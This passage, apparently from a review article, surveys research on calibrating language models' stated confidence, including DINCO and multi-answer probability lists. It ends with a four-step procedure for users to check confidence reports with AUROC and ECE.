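Two samples with the combined score did better than eight samples with either measure alone. This saves a lot of computation, because each sample from a reasoning model includes a long chain of reasoning. The average gain in mathematics is probably inflated by one of the three tasks, which has only 60 problems and whose AUROC rose from 0.664 to 0.895. Without that task, the average gain from one sample to two combined samples was about 8 points instead of 13.

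Stated confidence may add less when better signals are available. Boubnovski Martell, Stoisser and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Black-Box Confidence via Reasoning Trajectories*, tested Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They measured how close in meaning late passages of the reasoning were to the candidate answers, and used another model's judgements to estimate how hard each question was. Stated confidence added information to these two signals in only 6 of 18 settings. In a separate comparison on multiple-choice questions, combining all three signals with four samples gave a median AUROC of 0.78, compared with 0.71 for agreement among eight samples at a similar total cost.

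Outside models can also help without further samples. Li, Liu and colleagues (*Probability is Not Enough*, 2026) had two other models process a finished solution and counted the tokens where their predictions strongly disagreed. On DeepSeek-V3.2's mathematics solutions, using this count lowered the average ECE from 0.321–0.402 for stated confidence to 0.137–0.163. Some of this improvement may come simply from lowering inflated reports.

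### Several candidate answers

A model that has to divide 100% among several answers can't give 95% to each. In *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt*, Wang, Ma and Liu (2025) asked models to list all plausible answers with probabilities adding up to 100%. For open-ended questions, the list included "None of the above" to cover answers the model left out.

For GPT-4.1 on multiple-choice questions, AUROC rose from 0.648 with a single confidence report to 0.760 with the full list, and ECE fell from 0.263 to 0.136. The much smaller Qwen3-4B improved mainly in calibration. Its ECE fell from 0.425 to 0.202, but its AUROC rose only from 0.658 to 0.670. The list thus lowered the small model's confidence reports without making them much better at identifying errors.

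The method also failed on olympiad mathematics problems, where a model usually works towards one answer and has few alternatives to list. Qwen3-4B's accuracy fell from 73.4% to 67.0%, its AUROC fell from 0.741 to 0.653, and its ECE rose from 0.239 to 0.305. Listing alternatives also takes more tokens than giving a single report.

Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, object that a model can make the numbers in one list add up to 1 by simple arithmetic, which hides contradictions in its judgements. Their method, DINCO, asks about each candidate in a separate prompt and divides by the total:

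adjusted confidence = c₀ / max(1, c₀ + Σ wᵢcᵢ)

Here c₀ is the confidence in the model's answer and cᵢ is the confidence in alternative i. The weight wᵢ is small if the alternative duplicates another one or is compatible with the answer. If a model gives "Canberra" 95 and two other cities 5 and 0, the 95 is unchanged. If it gives three candidates for an obscure birth year 95, 90 and 65, the first becomes 95 / 2.5 = 38. The correction can therefore turn two reports of 95 into very different values, which ordinary recalibration can't do. But if a model gives every candidate 95 on every question, the correction lowers every report to the same number.

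DINCO then averages the result with agreement among samples. For Qwen3-8B on trivia, five alternatives and five samples gave an AUROC of 0.879, compared with 0.785 for agreement among ten samples. DINCO took 32% more computation, but agreement alone still had a lower AUROC even with 100 samples.

That test used true/false probabilities. When Wang and Stengel-Eskin used only the confidence numbers GPT-4.1 stated on difficult factual questions, DINCO had a better ECE than agreement (0.161 against 0.220) but a much worse AUROC (0.605 against 0.750). In that setting, plain agreement would be better for finding errors when token probabilities are unavailable.

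### A procedure for users

Before relying on a model's confidence reports, a user can check them in four steps, preferably on a few hundred questions from the intended task whose answers are known.

1. **Inspect the distribution.** Count how many answers share each confidence value, and how many more each threshold would reject than the one below it. If nearly all the reports are the same, no threshold will help.
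2. **Substitute answers.** Replace correct answers with plausible wrong ones and ask for confidence again. If it barely falls, the reports can't help choose between answers to the same question.
3. **Vary the format.** Reword the request, try labels instead of numbers, and move the answer from the model's message to the user's. If only the levels change, fit a separate correction for each format. If the order of the answers changes a lot, the reports are too unstable to use alone.
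4. **Report discrimination beside calibration.** Give AUROC, with ties counting half, as well as ECE and accuracy, and test any correction on questions that weren't used to fit it. Kim and Kang add that the stated confidence, any token probability and the correctness label must all refer to the same answer. If ECE is low but AUROC is close to 0.5, the user could replace every report with the model's average accuracy and lose almost nothing.
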